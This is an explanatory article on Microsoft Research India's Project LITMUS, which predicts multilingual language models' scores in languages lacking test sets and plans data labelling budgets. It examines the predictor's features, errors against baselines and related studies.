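# Project LITMUS: predicting how multilingual language models perform in languages without test data

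## Why most languages had no test set, and what Project LITMUS set out to do

Project LITMUS (Linguistically Inspired Training and testing of MUltilingual Systems) was a Microsoft Research India project on language models that handle roughly 100 languages. For any given task, only a few of those languages have test data, so developers can't test a model in the rest. The project's researchers collected existing test scores, trained small statistical models on them, and used these to estimate the missing scores. They also released a tool to help developers choose which languages to label data in.

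### How a model works in a language without labelled data

LITMUS first studied two massively multilingual models, Multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R. Both begin with pre-training, which requires only raw text. The training program hides words, and the model learns to fill them in. mBERT was pre-trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and XLM-R on web pages in 100. The models could support so many languages because raw text is easy to find for many of them.

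A pre-trained model learns a specific task through fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a dataset called XNLI, where the task is to read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave". Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, published 7,500 such pairs in English and the same pairs in 14 other languages, including French, Thai, Urdu and Swahili. These pairs are only for development and testing, and the training examples, about 393,000, are in English.

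So a developer fine-tunes XLM-R on the English examples and then runs it on the Swahili test. English is the pivot language because it supplies the labelled training data, and Swahili is a target language because the developer tests the model in it. XLM-R's pre-training text included Swahili, but the model gets most of the answers right without training on any labelled Swahili examples, which is called zero-shot transfer. A developer can also mix pivots, such as a lot of English with a little Hindi, and the choice of languages and amounts is called the training configuration.

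LITMUS was for languages that appear in a model's pre-training text but have no labelled test data. *The SUMEval 2022 Shared Task on Performance Prediction* (Ahuja, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem so that every pivot and target language comes from the set of pre-training languages. The researchers did not design the method for languages absent from the pre-training text. One of the predictor's inputs is the logarithm of the amount of pre-training text in the target language, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

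### Eleven languages out of a hundred

In *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets*, Ahuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2022) measured the shortage of test data using 18 multilingual datasets from 2015 to 2021 that they found in a public repository. The median dataset covered 11 languages, while mBERT and XLM-R each support about 100. Only three datasets covered more than 20: WikiANN (100 languages), for finding names; Tatoeba (73), for matching sentences with their translations; and UDPOS (57), for tagging parts of speech. No inference or question-answering dataset covered more than 15, the number in XNLI.

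The languages were also rather alike. In 14 of the 18 datasets, more than half of the languages were Indo-European, and in WikiNEuRal all of them were. TyDiQA, a question-answering dataset, was deliberately more varied, with 11 languages from nine families. Ahuja and colleagues welcome this but doubt that ten or eleven languages can represent everything that affects a model's score, from the amount of pre-training text to how the model splits words into pieces.

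Coverage also leaned towards well-resourced languages. To show this, they used a classification from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), another study from Microsoft Research India. The classification sorts almost 2,500 languages by their number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and their number of Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for the amount of raw text available.

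| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
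| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The 18 datasets mostly covered languages in classes 4 and 5. Swahili, the best-covered language in class 2 or below, appeared in 5 of them.

LITMUS depends on unlabelled text and makes up for a lack of labelled data. It was meant for languages like the Rising Stars, which have a strong presence on the web but too little labelled data. The Left-Behinds have almost no text of any kind, so there is almost nothing to pre-train on, and a predictor of this sort does not work for them.

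That was the situation in 2021. Larger collections followed, and *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) lists MEGA (2023) with 70 languages and MEGAVERSE (2024) with 83. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) has the most recent count, 219 languages across 242 datasets. Swahili now ranks with Hindi, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic among the best-covered languages, each in at least 19 datasets.

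The coverage is thin, though. About 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, so researchers can't check results for those languages against a second dataset. Languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests for one to three kinds of task, while the median for the Winners is 14. The audit is not directly comparable with the 2022 survey, because it counts languages across all datasets together and Uppadhyay and colleagues deliberately included collections for under-represented regions. In newer fields, benchmarks again tend to cover few languages. Most benchmarks for models that combine images and text cover between 4 and 30, according to *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025).

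### Why the average is a poor guide

A developer who wants to release a product in an untested language would take a risk by relying on the model's average over the tested ones, because accuracy can vary widely even among the tested languages. *XTREME-R* (2021), a collection of multilingual tests, reports that XLM-R's accuracy on XNLI ranges from 71.2 to 88.7 across 15 languages, with an average of 79.2. That average is 8 points too high for the weakest language and 9.5 too low for the strongest.

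Performance can vary more across languages than it does on XNLI. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020), the predecessor of that collection, tested mBERT on finding names in 40 languages after fine-tuning it on English. The model scored 85.2 in English and 3.6 in Thai, so no single number can describe its performance across languages.

Test results from a related language are not a safe substitute either. Amharic and Arabic are both Semitic languages, but Joshi and colleagues cite a system for matching English sentences with their translations that had an error rate of 7.8% for Arabic and 60.7% for Amharic.

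The average score over the tested languages is also probably too high for an untested language more often than it is too low, because test sets favour well-resourced languages and scores tend to rise with the amount of pre-training text. Ahuja and colleagues call this average an unbiased estimate of how the model does in general. That would be true if the tested languages had been drawn at random from the 100, but their own survey shows that they were not.

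Besides deciding whether to release the product, the developer may need to improve it. If the model's score in some language is too low, training on a few labelled examples in that language or a related one may raise it. *LITMUS Predictor* (Srinivasan, Kholkar and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the project's tool, points out that the gain per example differs widely between tasks and languages, and that adding data in one language can help or harm performance in another. Without test sets, a developer with money for a few thousand labels has little evidence for choosing which languages to spend it on.

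### Three remedies and what they cost

Building the missing test sets would take a lot of work, as XNLI shows. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each of 2,500 English sentences, four more workers relabelled every pair, and professional translators then translated the premises and hypotheses separately. Translation can still make a label wrong. In one pair, the English "upright" became "sitting upright" in Chinese, which turned an entailment into a contradiction, though Conneau and colleagues found such cases to be rare. Extending XNLI from 15 languages to 100 would require another 637,500 translated pairs for that one task. For some languages, Srinivasan and colleagues note, experts or crowd workers are hard to find even with money to pay them.

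Spending on benchmarks alone has not closed the gap. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and estimated that their datasets cost more than $11 million, a rough figure that assumes ten cents per example. Although the review excluded English-only benchmarks, English was still the most common language, with Chinese, Spanish, French and German close behind.

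Test sets can also become less reliable once they are public, because their items can end up in a model's training text and the scores then partly reflect memory. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of this in seven recent models by comparing scores on the original items with scores on paraphrases. They flagged 67.9% of model-language combinations for PAWS-X, a paraphrase-detection dataset from 2019, and none for MILU, a 2024 test in Indian languages. Predicting scores doesn't avoid this problem, because a predictor that learns from inflated scores will predict inflated scores.

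A cheaper option is to machine-translate an existing test set. Hu and colleagues did this for XNLI and for XQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and compared the results with those from the professionally translated versions. The machine-translated XNLI overstated mBERT's accuracy by 2.4 points, while the machine-translated XQuAD understated its score by 3.0. These errors are small, but they go in opposite directions, so a developer could not correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. The comparison also favors machine translation, because the professional versions were themselves translated from English.

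Translating test sets has other drawbacks. The translation service charges a fee, and its quality is likely to be worst in the languages that most need test data. Some labels also can't be carried over to the translated text. An XNLI label applies to a whole pair of sentences, so it stays the same after translation, but part-of-speech tagging labels each word, and translation changes the words and their order.

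A translated test may also fail to measure the right thing. Wu and colleagues compared benchmark results with human judgments of the same models. A test written in Chinese for Chinese users had a correlation of 0.68 with those judgments, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for translated equivalents. The comparison covers only one language and a handful of tests, but it supports the suspicion that translated questions still reflect English concerns.

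LITMUS took the remaining option, predicting a language's score from known scores for other languages. The researchers describe each language by a few features, such as its amount of pre-training text and its distance from the pivot language, and a regression model learns how these relate to performance. The model can then predict the score for a new language without anyone having to write, label or translate a sentence in it.

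Prediction still requires somebody to fine-tune and test the model many times to produce the known scores, which requires test sets in at least some languages. The predicted scores are estimates, and their errors tend to be larger for languages on which the predictor has no scores. Srinivasan and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the method needed improvement before it could replace new test sets. A predicted score also doesn't give developers a list of wrong answers to learn from, as a real test does.

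### The project and its people

Microsoft Research's project database entry, *Project LITMUS* (2021), gives the start date as 1 July 2020 and lists Kalika Bali, Tanuja Ganu and Sunayana Sitaram as the researchers. The stated goal was to find ways to evaluate massively multilingual models and to suggest how to improve them through data collection and training. The same group ran two related projects, ELLORA on low-resource languages and Mélange on mixed language.

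Anirudh Srinivasan and Kabir Ahuja led most of the papers, at different times. Srinivasan led the first paper on prediction, which came out in October 2021, and was joint first author of the 2022 tool paper with Gauri Kholkar and Rahul Kejriwal. Ahuja, who was not an author of either, led or co-led the papers that followed in 2022, including the survey of 18 datasets and the paper on the SUMEval competition, in which outside teams tried to beat the LITMUS predictor. Monojit Choudhury and Sandipan Dandapat were co-authors throughout.

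Ahuja, Choudhury and Dandapat (2022), in *On the Economics of Multilingual Few-shot Learning*, used production functions from economics to compare the cost-effectiveness of machine-translated and manually created training data. In their case study on TyDiQA, the cheapest way to reach the best performance always included some manually created data, as long as translation wasn't free.

By April 2023 Choudhury had moved to another part of Microsoft. In a talk on the project that month, *Predicting and Explaining Cross-lingual Zero-shot and Few-shot Transfer in LLMs*, Choudhury said that a working predictor can estimate missing scores, help plan data collection, and show which factors make transfer between languages succeed.

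Microsoft has since ended the project, and Microsoft Research's *LITMUS* page is now an archive. *LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) continues the work with a different method, using language-model agents to find evidence in published papers and infer missing scores from it. Avni Mittal is at Microsoft, Shanu Kumar and Choudhury are at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, and Dandapat is at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad. Their reason for the work is much the same as in 2020: many combinations of task, model and language have no published results.

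## Building the predictor and using it to plan data labelling

Each training example for the LITMUS predictor pairs a few numbers describing the pivot and target languages with the language model's score.

### Collecting the scores

In their 2021 paper, Srinivasan and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on one pivot language at a time and tested each fine-tuned model in every target language. For XNLI, they used the same 15 languages as pivots and targets, which gave 225 scores per model. For the 14 pivots other than English, they presumably used translations of XNLI's English training examples. UDPOS gave 957 scores from 29 pivots and 33 targets, and WikiANN gave 1,600 from 40 of each.

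On XNLI, a target language's score barely changes with the pivot. English does well and the less-resourced languages do worse, whichever language supplies the training data. The 225 scores therefore give little more information for predicting the score of a sixteenth language than 15 scores would, one for each language.

### Describing the languages with four features

The first feature is the base-10 logarithm of the amount of pre-training text in the target language. English has far more text in mBERT's corpus than German, which comes second, and the logarithm shrinks such gaps. If the text were measured in words, a language with a billion words would get a 9 and one with ten million would get a 7.

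The second feature measures how well the pre-training text covers the target language's grammatical traits. A model pre-trained on little text with a given trait may do badly in languages that have it. The paper's example is Yoruba, which counts in twenties, while most of mBERT's languages with a recorded number system count in tens. Comrie's *Numeral Bases* lists 125 languages with a decimal system and 20 with a purely base-20 one.

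The traits come from a database of over 2,000 languages, which Dryer and Haspelmath (2013), in *WALS Online*, describe as the work of 55 authors using reference grammars and similar material. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped the traits that concern sounds and turned the rest into 541 yes-or-no traits. They then calculated the feature in three steps:

1. For each trait, add up the pre-training text of all the languages that have it.
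2. Rank the traits from the most text to the least.
3. For each trait of the target language, divide 1 by the trait's rank, and average the results.

For example, a hypothetical language with three recorded traits, ranked 1, 4 and 20, would score (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.43. A language whose traits all rank low would score close to 0.

This formula, a mean reciprocal rank, was meant to pick up rare traits, but it is much more sensitive to common ones. If the third trait in the example ranked 500th instead of 20th, the score would fall only from 0.43 to 0.42, while moving the first trait from rank 1 to rank 2 would lower it to 0.27. English also has so much text that nearly all its traits rank high, so the feature partly measures how much a language resembles English.

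Reducing 541 traits to one number also loses detail, though possibly not much that matters. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) used 387 grammatical traits of 24 languages to predict how much pre-training on one language helps another. The predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.71 using all the traits and at 0.69 using only ten. Many traits occur together, so a few can stand in for the rest.

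The third feature measures how much vocabulary the pivot and target share. mBERT and XLM-R each split words into pieces, called subwords, using a single list for all their languages. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each language's Wikipedia text through the model's splitter and noted which subwords appeared. They ignored any that occurred five times or fewer, which for some languages removed as many as half of the subwords. The feature is the number of subwords that both languages use, divided by the number that at least one uses. If a pivot used 8,000 subwords and a target 6,000, with 2,000 in common, the overlap would be 2,000 / 12,000 = 0.17.

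The fourth feature is the syntactic distance between the pivot and the target. It comes from URIEL, a database that describes each language as a list of ones and zeros showing whether it has traits such as a particular word order. The more alike two lists are, the smaller the distance.

URIEL's distances are not fully reliable because the database has many gaps. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024) tried to recalculate the distances in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* and found that 43% of URIEL's 4,005 languages have no syntactic data. URIEL appears to fill in ones for all the syntactic traits of these languages, which makes any two of them identical in syntax. When a language is missing only some entries, URIEL appears to treat those traits as absent. The languages of mBERT and XLM-R are better documented than most, but gaps are most likely in the low-resource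 ones, where developers most need predictions. *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor database that adds trait data for 2,898 languages.

The first two features depend only on the target, and the other two also depend on the pivot. Before training the predictor, Srinivasan and colleagues rescaled every feature so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1.

### Turning features into a score

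The regression model is XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no checks that ends in a number. The first check might be whether the target language has more than a certain amount of pre-training text, and the next whether its distance from the pivot is below 0.4.

One tree gives only a rough prediction, so XGBoost adds more, one at a time. As XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains, each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, and the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. XGBoost also shrinks each correction. Suppose the true score is 70 and the trees so far predict 60. The gap is 10, but with a learning rate of 0.1 the next tree adds only 1 point. That leaves a gap of 9, so the following tree adds 0.9. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, explain that these small steps limit the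 influence of any single tree. They also add a penalty for trees with many end points or large values at those points, which makes the model less likely to fit quirks of the training data.

Srinivasan and colleagues chose XGBoost because it did better than a neural network on the few datasets where they compared the two. They used 100 trees, each up to ten checks deep, with a learning rate of 0.1. A tree ten checks deep can have 1,024 end points, more than the number of XNLI scores, so a close fit to the known scores is no evidence that the predictor works on new ones.

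Trees also can't extrapolate. If a new language has less pre-training text than any language with known scores, every check on text size gives the same result for it as for the known language with the least text. The predictor then treats the two as equal on that feature, however large the real difference.

### Mixing several pivot languages

For the predictor, Srinivasan and colleagues represented a mix of pivots as a vector, a list with one number for each possible pivot. Each number is the amount of labelled data in that language. With 15 possible pivots, the vector for a mix of 1,000 English and 1,000 Hindi examples has 1,000 for English, 1,000 for Hindi, and 0 for the other 13 languages.

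To train this version, they fine-tuned XLM-R on 256 data mixes for XNLI, 1,664 for UDPOS and 1,592 for WikiANN. Testing each model in every target language gave 3,840, 94,848 and 141,688 scores, respectively.

The number of features grows too, because the target now has a vocabulary overlap and a distance for every pivot. With *p* pivots there are 2 + 3*p* features, or 47 for XNLI. The researchers also tried setting the overlaps and distances to zero for pivots not in the mix, and leaving them out entirely, which cuts the number to 2 + *p*, or 17. No option was best on every dataset, so they used the smallest feature set in their later experiments.

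When the target is an unseen language, the shortest list gives the predictor only the language's amount of pre-training text and its trait score. Two unseen languages with the same values for these get the same prediction for every mix, even if one is closely related to Hindi and the mix is mostly Hindi.

Giving each pivot its own slot causes another problem, whichever list the researchers use. If a language never served as a pivot in the known scores, its slot always held 0, and a tree can't learn from a number that never changes. The predictor will therefore show no gain from labelling data in that language. A developer can use it to compare languages that already have some labelled data for the task, but not to estimate how much the first labels in a new language would help.

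### What the LITMUS Predictor tool does

The team released the predictor as a web tool and as code. According to the tool paper by Srinivasan and colleagues, a user enters the model (mBERT or XLM-R), the task (XNLI, UDPOS or WikiANN), one or more training configurations, and the target languages. Users with their own scores can train a predictor for another task or model.

The tool returns a grid of predicted scores, with a row for each configuration and a column for each target. The code that Srinivasan and colleagues released includes a sample comparison of two data mixes for XLM-R, which combine 1,000 English examples with either 1,000 Hindi or 1,000 Arabic ones. The targets are English, French, German, Hindi, Arabic and Russian, so the grid has 12 predictions. Cells are green if the prediction is better than average, amber if equal and red if worse. The tool also highlights the configuration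 with the highest total and gives the expected error.

The colors are relative, so a green cell doesn't mean that the model is good enough to release in that language. To judge that, the developer has to look at the predicted score and its expected error.

### Planning which languages to label

The tool also suggests how to spend a labelling budget. The user picks a starting configuration, enters how many new examples they can afford, and lists the languages in which they could collect them. They can also cap the number of examples for any language and set a minimum for the average score or for the score in a particular target language.

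The tool looks for the division of the budget with the best predicted result. It uses beam search, which keeps only a few promising options at each step, because the number of possible divisions grows too quickly to try them all. With ten languages and ten possible amounts for each, there are ten billion combinations.

The search starts by giving every language its maximum, which is its cap or, if it has none, the whole budget. It then trims these amounts until the total fits the budget. Suppose a developer has a budget of 1,000 labels for Hindi, Swahili and Arabic. The search starts with 1,000 in each, or 3,000 in total. If it trims 500 at a time, there are three possible first cuts, one per language. The predictor estimates the scores after each cut, and the search keeps, say, the best two plans and trims those the same way. After four rounds the total is down to 1,000, and the tool shows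 the best remaining plan as a pie chart with the expected improvement.

Beam search doesn't guarantee that this plan is optimal, though the tool paper calls it that. The search may drop a plan that looks poor at the first cut but would have led to the best final result. The budget also counts examples, not money, so the search treats Swahili and Hindi labels as equally expensive. A developer who pays more for one of them can adjust for that only roughly, with the caps.

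### Raising the average or the minimum

The best plan depends on what the developer wants to improve. The tool can maximize either the average score across the target languages, with weights if some matter more, or the lowest score among them. Suppose one plan would give two languages scores of 80 and 40, and another would give them 62 and 55. The first plan has the higher average, 60 compared with 58.5, but the second has the higher lowest score, 55 compared with 40.

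The two objectives come from *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021), a paper on how to choose between models. Choudhury and Deshpande call the average utilitarian, because it counts only the total benefit, and the minimum Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off. The choice of objective can change which model looks better. In published results for part-of-speech tagging, XLM-R's average was 0.3 points higher than that of another model, MMTE (72.6 against 72.3), but its minimum was about 27 points lower (15.9 against 43.1).

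Choudhury and Deshpande prefer the minimum, partly for fairness and partly because a developer may not know which languages will matter most after release. Raising the minimum protects against the worst case, in which the weakest language matters most.

Maximizing the minimum score ignores every language but the lowest-scoring one. This rule ranks scores of 62 and 55 above scores of 95 and 54, which few developers would do. It also depends on a single prediction, and a language can have a low score because its test set is faulty. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking such outliers before applying either rule. As a compromise, developers can use the tool to maximize the average while setting a minimum score for each language.

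The choice of objective could change a labelling plan, as in the case of Japanese part-of-speech tagging. Srinivasan and colleagues found that fine-tuning XLM-R on Japanese helped only Japanese, and that fine-tuning on other languages did not help Japanese. Japanese labels would therefore barely raise the average score over dozens of target languages, so a planner that maximizes the average would tend to spend the budget on other languages. If Japanese had the lowest score, a planner that maximizes the minimum score would have to choose Japanese labels, since labels in other languages would not raise it.

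### Does the advice work?

Srinivasan and colleagues report no trial in which someone labelled data according to a recommended plan and measured the gain. Instead, they argue that the predictor is usually right about which of two configurations is better, even where its scores are some way off, and that choosing a plan requires only the ranking. That is reasonable, but a search through thousands of plans tends to select those whose scores the predictor overestimates, so the real gain may be smaller than the predicted one.

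Evidence from real scores exists for a simpler decision, the choice of a single pivot. Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared several ways of making it on ten tasks. One was a trained ranker, a set of boosted trees like XGBoost that learned from known scores. Another needed no scores and picked the pivot with the lowest average of six distances from the target, such as those in grammar, geography and script. For each target language they calculated how far the chosen pivot fell short of the best one, as a percentage of the best one's score. These are some of the results for XLM-R, where lower is better:

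| Task | Trained ranker | Average of six distances | Always English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification (Taxi1500) | 10.0 | 29.9 | 44.9 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 24.9 | 27.9 | 13.0 |
| Part-of-speech tagging (Universal Dependencies) | 19.0 | 15.7 | 24.8 |
| Finding names (WikiANN) | 14.5 | 13.4 | 21.8 |

Ng and colleagues recommend a trained ranker when scores for the task exist, and the average of distances when they don't. The ranker did far better than the average on Taxi1500, but the average did slightly better on part-of-speech tagging and finding names, two of the three tasks in the LITMUS tool. On SIB-200, always choosing English beat both. A developer should therefore compare a planner's suggestion with these alternatives before paying for labels.

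Dividing a budget among several languages is harder than choosing one pivot, and we still lack evidence on it. Harmsen and colleagues suggest using their predictor to propose mixtures of languages for pre-training, but they too leave the testing to future work.

### Translated or manually created examples

The planner decides how many examples to add in each language, but not whether to pay people to create them or translate English ones by machine. In the cost study, Ahuja and colleagues modelled this choice for one target language at a time with a formula:

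score = *z* + *a* · *T*^α + *b* · *M*^β

Here *z* is the score after fine-tuning on English alone, *T* is the number of machine-translated examples and *M* is the number of manual ones. The other four values come from fitting the formula to real scores. The exponents α and β lie between 0 and 1, so each additional example adds less than the one before.

They fitted the formula to results from TyDiQA, the question-answering dataset, after fine-tuning mBERT on 3,080 combinations of English, translated and manual data across eight target languages. With about 3,700 English examples, the fitted values for Swahili imply that the first 100 manual examples add 6 points and the next 900 add 8, while 1,000 translated examples add about 1 point.

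Ahuja and colleagues conclude that adding one manual example raised the score at least ten times as much as adding one translated example. Their fitted values mostly support this, but for Finnish, with 1,000 examples of each kind and the full English data, the ratio is about 7.

The cheapest mix of manual and translated examples depends on their relative prices. If a translated Swahili example costs a tenth as much as a manual one, the formula gives about three manual examples for each translated one. If it costs a hundredth as much, the formula gives about 12 translated examples for each manual one. Once all the English examples have been translated, any further gains have to come from manual data. For Telugu, translation added almost nothing when all the English data was available, so the best plan was to buy only manual examples.

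The study's main conclusion, that the cheapest plan always includes some manual data unless translation is free, depends heavily on the formula. With an exponent between 0 and 1, the gain per example grows without limit as the number of examples approaches zero, so the first manual example is worth buying at any price, regardless of the data. If the formula gave the first examples a large but limited effect, translation alone could be the best plan for a small budget.

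The formula's typical error on held-out combinations was 5.8 points. Gaussian process regression, which doesn't assume a fixed shape, had an error of 2.4 points. Ahuja and colleagues found similar trends with both methods, so the broad advantage of manual data probably doesn't depend on the formula, but the exact proportions might.

Fitting either model requires scores for a range of amounts of target-language data, so a developer needs some labelled examples in that language before using the method to plan the purchase of more. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a language's features might predict the trade-off, as they predict scores in LITMUS. This would extend the method to languages without labelled data.

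## Testing the predictions on held-out languages

In their 2021 paper, Srinivasan and colleagues tested the predictor separately for two cases. In the first, a language already has test results, and a developer wants to know how a new mix of training data would change its score. In the second, which motivated LITMUS, the language has no test results.

### Seen and unseen languages

Both tests hide some known scores, train the predictor on the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden scores, but they differ in which scores they hide.

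For seen languages, the test hides scores for individual training configurations. XNLI has 225 scores from models fine-tuned on a single pivot language each. The researchers might hide the Swahili score of the model fine-tuned on Hindi and train the predictor on the other 224, which include Swahili's scores with the 14 other pivots. Since XNLI scores barely change with the pivot, the predictor can do well by repeating those Swahili scores.

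The test for unseen languages is called leave one language out. For Swahili, for example, the researchers hide all 15 Swahili scores and train the predictor on the 210 scores for other target languages. The predictor then estimates Swahili's scores from the language's features. The researchers repeat this for every language and average the errors. In the one-pivot version, Swahili can still appear in the training scores as a pivot for other languages. The version with mixed pivots is stricter because its training scores come only from mixes with no Swahili data.

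A low error on seen languages is therefore little reason to trust the predictor on a new one. A low error on unseen languages can also mislead unless it is compared with a mean baseline, which is the error from predicting the average of the known scores. For mBERT on XNLI, the predictor was off by 2.8 points on unseen languages, but predicting the average was off by only 3.3 because XNLI scores are so close together.

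### The 2021 errors

These are the one-pivot results. Each figure is a mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and true scores, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and dataset | Seen languages | Unseen languages | Mean baseline for unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, XNLI | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| mBERT, UDPOS | 6.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| mBERT, WikiANN | 9.4 | 15.5 | 13.7 |
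| XLM-R, XNLI | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| XLM-R, UDPOS | 8.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| XLM-R, WikiANN | 8.6 | 12.9 | 12.5 |

In three of the six cases, the predictor did worse than the mean baseline on unseen languages. In the other three, it did better by less than half a point.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tested XLM-R with mixed pivots, using each of the three options for the pivot features (the vocabulary overlaps and distances).

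| Dataset | Seen, no pivot features | Unseen, no pivot features | Unseen, all pivot features | Unseen, zeros for unused pivots | Mean baseline for unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| UDPOS | 0.4 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| WikiANN | 0.6 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 9.5 |

On seen languages, the errors in predicting XLM-R's scores on UDPOS and WikiANN fell from more than 8 points to less than 1, probably because the predictor now had over a thousand scores for each language, many from similar mixes. On XNLI, which had far fewer mixes, the error rose from 0.5 to 1.3. On unseen languages, the predictor without pivot features nearly halved the baseline's error on XNLI, but it matched the baseline on UDPOS and did slightly worse on WikiANN.

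The pivot features seem to help with unseen languages, although the researchers left them out of their later experiments. Including all the features reduced the error on all three datasets, and setting the unused ones to zero brought the error on WikiANN 2 points below the baseline.

The averages also hide large differences between languages. On UDPOS, the error was under 5 points for many languages but varied widely for others, with some of the widest ranges for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Without a test set, a developer can't be sure which group a new language belongs to.

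The paper on the LITMUS tool is more optimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues report errors on unseen languages of 4.62 points for XNLI, 8.08 for UDPOS and 9.93 for WikiANN, and call the predictions "fairly accurate". They don't give a mean baseline, and only the XNLI error would be an improvement on the mixed-pivot baselines from 2021. The 2021 paper, which shares most of its authors with the tool paper, concludes that the predictor does well only for languages with some known scores, and that its ability to generalize to unseen ones is "still limited".

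### Ranking languages and training configurations

Predicted scores can be useful even when they are wrong, as long as they put the options in the right order. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the ordering on pairs of scores. Some pairs were for two target languages under the same training configuration, and others were for two configurations with the same target language. The predictor was right if it put the pair in the same order as the true scores.

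For unseen languages, the predictor ordered 96 to 98% of language pairs and 90 to 96% of configuration pairs correctly. In the tool paper, Srinivasan and colleagues concede that errors on unseen languages are high for some tasks, but they rely on this result to argue that the labelling planner only needs to rank plans correctly.

Ranking is not always enough, though. A planner who wants to raise the average over several languages has to weigh a gain in one against a loss in another, so the sizes of the differences matter too. The pairs in the test were also sampled at random, while a planner often has to choose between nearly equal plans.

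The test also had weak baselines. For configurations, the baseline picked whichever had more labelled examples in total, regardless of language. It was right 49 to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. A stronger baseline would pick the configuration with the higher average score across the known languages. That might do well, because the predictor ordered configurations about as accurately for unseen languages as for seen ones, which suggests that a good mix for one language is often good for others.

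To predict which of two languages would score higher, the baseline gave the unseen language the average score of the known ones. It was right 40 to 48% of the time, which is surprisingly low. This method should fail mainly when the other language's score falls between the unseen language's true score and the average. If scores are evenly spread, it should get about three in four pairs right, so there may have been a problem with the comparison.

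The predictor's accuracy in ordering languages is also hard to reconcile with its large errors. UDPOS had 57 target languages in this experiment. If the predictor orders an unseen language correctly against 96.5% of the others, it places that language within about two ranks of its true position on average. A developer could then estimate the language's score from the languages ranked next to it, and should usually be off by less than 7.8 points.

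Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the predictor learned whether the features raise or lower a score, but not by how much. This is plausible for the lowest-ranked language, whose rank doesn't show how low its score is. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because the predictor's average error was about as large as the mean baseline's. Until someone repeats the ranking test with better baselines, the test only weakly supports the labelling advice.

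### Prediction compared with machine translation

In their 2022 survey paper, Ahuja and colleagues compared predicting mBERT's scores with estimating them from machine-translated test sets, using the XNLI, XQuAD, TyDiQA and PAWS-X datasets. For each language, they hid the real score, translated the test set from a pivot language (usually English), and used mBERT's score on the translation as the estimate. In the question-answering tests, they put tags around each answer before translating so that they could find it afterwards.

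They compared this with two predictors, XGBoost and Group Lasso, a linear model trained on several tasks at once. These are the average errors in points:

| Dataset | Mean baseline | Machine translation | XGBoost | Group Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 7.2 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| XNLI | 5.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| XQuAD | 6.9 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| TyDiQA | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Both predictors beat the mean baseline on every dataset, a better result than in 2021. Translation was the most accurate method on XNLI and XQuAD, but on TyDiQA it was no better than the mean baseline.

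The likely reason is how the datasets were made. Human translators produced the PAWS-X, XNLI and XQuAD tests from English originals. A machine translation of the English test has the same questions as the real test in slightly different words, so mBERT should get a similar score on both. TyDiQA's creators wrote the questions separately in each language, so a translated test has different questions from the real one, and they may be easier or harder.

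The TyDiQA results are more relevant to developers, because users write their own text rather than translating it from English. However, TyDiQA is only one dataset, and translation did better than the predictors for Telugu.

### The SUMEval competition

Microsoft and two American universities ran the SUMEval competition in 2022, with the LITMUS predictor as the baseline. The competition's web page, Microsoft's *SUMEval 2022* (2022), describes a sample task in which XLM-R is fine-tuned on 5,000 English, 2,000 Arabic, 1,000 Finnish and 3,000 Korean question-answering examples. Teams had to predict the model's scores in languages such as Telugu and Japanese, using known scores from other mixes of training data.

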